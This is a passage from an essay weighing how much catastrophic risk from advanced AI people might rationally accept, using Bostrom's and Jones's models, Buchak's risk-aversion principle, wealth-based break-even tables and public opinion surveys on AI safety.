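Giving priority to the badly off favours the old and a quicker launch if the badly off are the people with the fewest years left, but it favours the young and a longer wait if they are the people who have lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom rejects the second measure with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a certain drug. There is only one dose, which would let one of them live to 50, and the 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. But Bostrom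 accepts that the best wait becomes significantly longer if life beyond about 70 adds little, because the old have already had a full life and the young could still miss out on one.

Wealth matters in a similar way in Jones's models. With a curvature of 2, the break-even risk for infinite wealth is inversely proportional to what a person consumes now:

| Consumption per year | Break-even risk for infinite wealth | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
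|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 29% | 46% |
| $20,000 | 14% | 36% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 7.1% | 30% |
| $80,000 | 3.6% | 28% |
| $200,000 | 1.4% | 26% |

All of these people have the same utility curve, so the poorest are no less risk-averse than the richest, but they gain more from AI. If AI also extends life, the gap between them narrows, because rich and poor benefit alike from a lower death rate.

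This makes a blanket duty of caution uncomfortable. Refusing a 5% risk on everyone's behalf is right for someone who consumes $200,000 a year but wrong for someone who consumes $10,000. In Buchak's example, choosing ice leaves the patient with at most moderate pain, whereas refusing AI could deprive a person with a year to live of nearly everything they might have had. Even with a k of 2.6, that person should accept a 94% risk. Assuming that strangers are cautious doesn't justify assuming that they are also young, healthy and rich.

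A weak point in this argument is that it assumes the benefits of AI would reach the poor, who would suffer as much as anyone in a catastrophe. Jones's model gives everyone the same infinite wealth, and Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries would gain most. If a successful launch mainly enriched the companies that built the AI, poorer people would have less reason than anyone else to accept the risk.

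### What risks do people say they would accept?

Buchak's principle tells choosers to use people's actual attitudes to risk when they know them, which gives choosers a reason to ask people about their attitudes. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians that he co-authored. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The article paraphrases the survey questions instead of quoting them, and small changes in wording can shift answers a lot.

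Aversion to risk in their own lives can't plausibly explain that refusal. Under expected value, gaining 20 years would justify a 33% risk for someone with 40 years left. Refusing even a 1% risk would require a k of about 40, far above Buchak's limit of 2.6. She would have to say either that half of Australians are unreasonable or that something else explains their answers.

Several other explanations are more believable. People may doubt that AI would deliver the benefits, or object to companies imposing the risk. They may care about their grandchildren, which Bostrom gives as one reason an old person's stated preferences can differ from their interests. As Jones notes, many people think a chance of human extinction is worse than the deaths of an equal share of the population. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of informal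 online polls, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count humanity's loss of power to AI as doom.

Noetel also reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. On Bostrom's figures, someone with 40 years left who cared only about living longer should support that delay only if successful AI would give them less than about 50 years. If it would give them 1,400 years, the delay would shorten their life expectancy by more than 200 years. Most respondents also supported 50-year delays, which many of them would not outlive. So either they expect little from AI for themselves or they care a great deal about those who come after them. Either way, counting their own life-years on Bostrom's assumptions is a poor guide to what they want.

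American voters seem to prefer safety requirements for AI to a ban. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI systems. Voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, and a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. These answers rank the policies but don't measure how much risk voters would accept. Someone who thinks standards would make AI almost perfectly safe and someone who would tolerate a 10% risk could both have chosen standards.

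Individual researchers sometimes state how much risk they would accept. In his 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. That figure is for an optional gamble with knowledge as the reward, so we can't infer from it how much risk he would accept for a cure for ageing, or if somebody else were going to launch a risky AI anyway.

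Regulators allow only far lower probabilities for much smaller disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is a one-in-10,000 chance per reactor per year, and most such accidents would kill few people or none. For catastrophes in general, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. Governments have no comparable figure for AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) states that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

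Taken literally, the Australian public's standard for AI would be very strict. According to Noetel, 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. A 0.5% risk of doom is 150,000 times that, yet most respondents supported a delay that would only bring the risk down to 0.5%. They may have preferred the delay without accepting a launch at the end of it, or they may have meant only that AI should be very safe. Engineers made aviation this safe by learning from decades of crashes. Nobody can test a superintelligence that way, and nobody can yet show that its chance of killing everyone is below one in 30 million. For now, making such a strict standard mandatory would amount to the ban that most American voters rejected in favour of standards.
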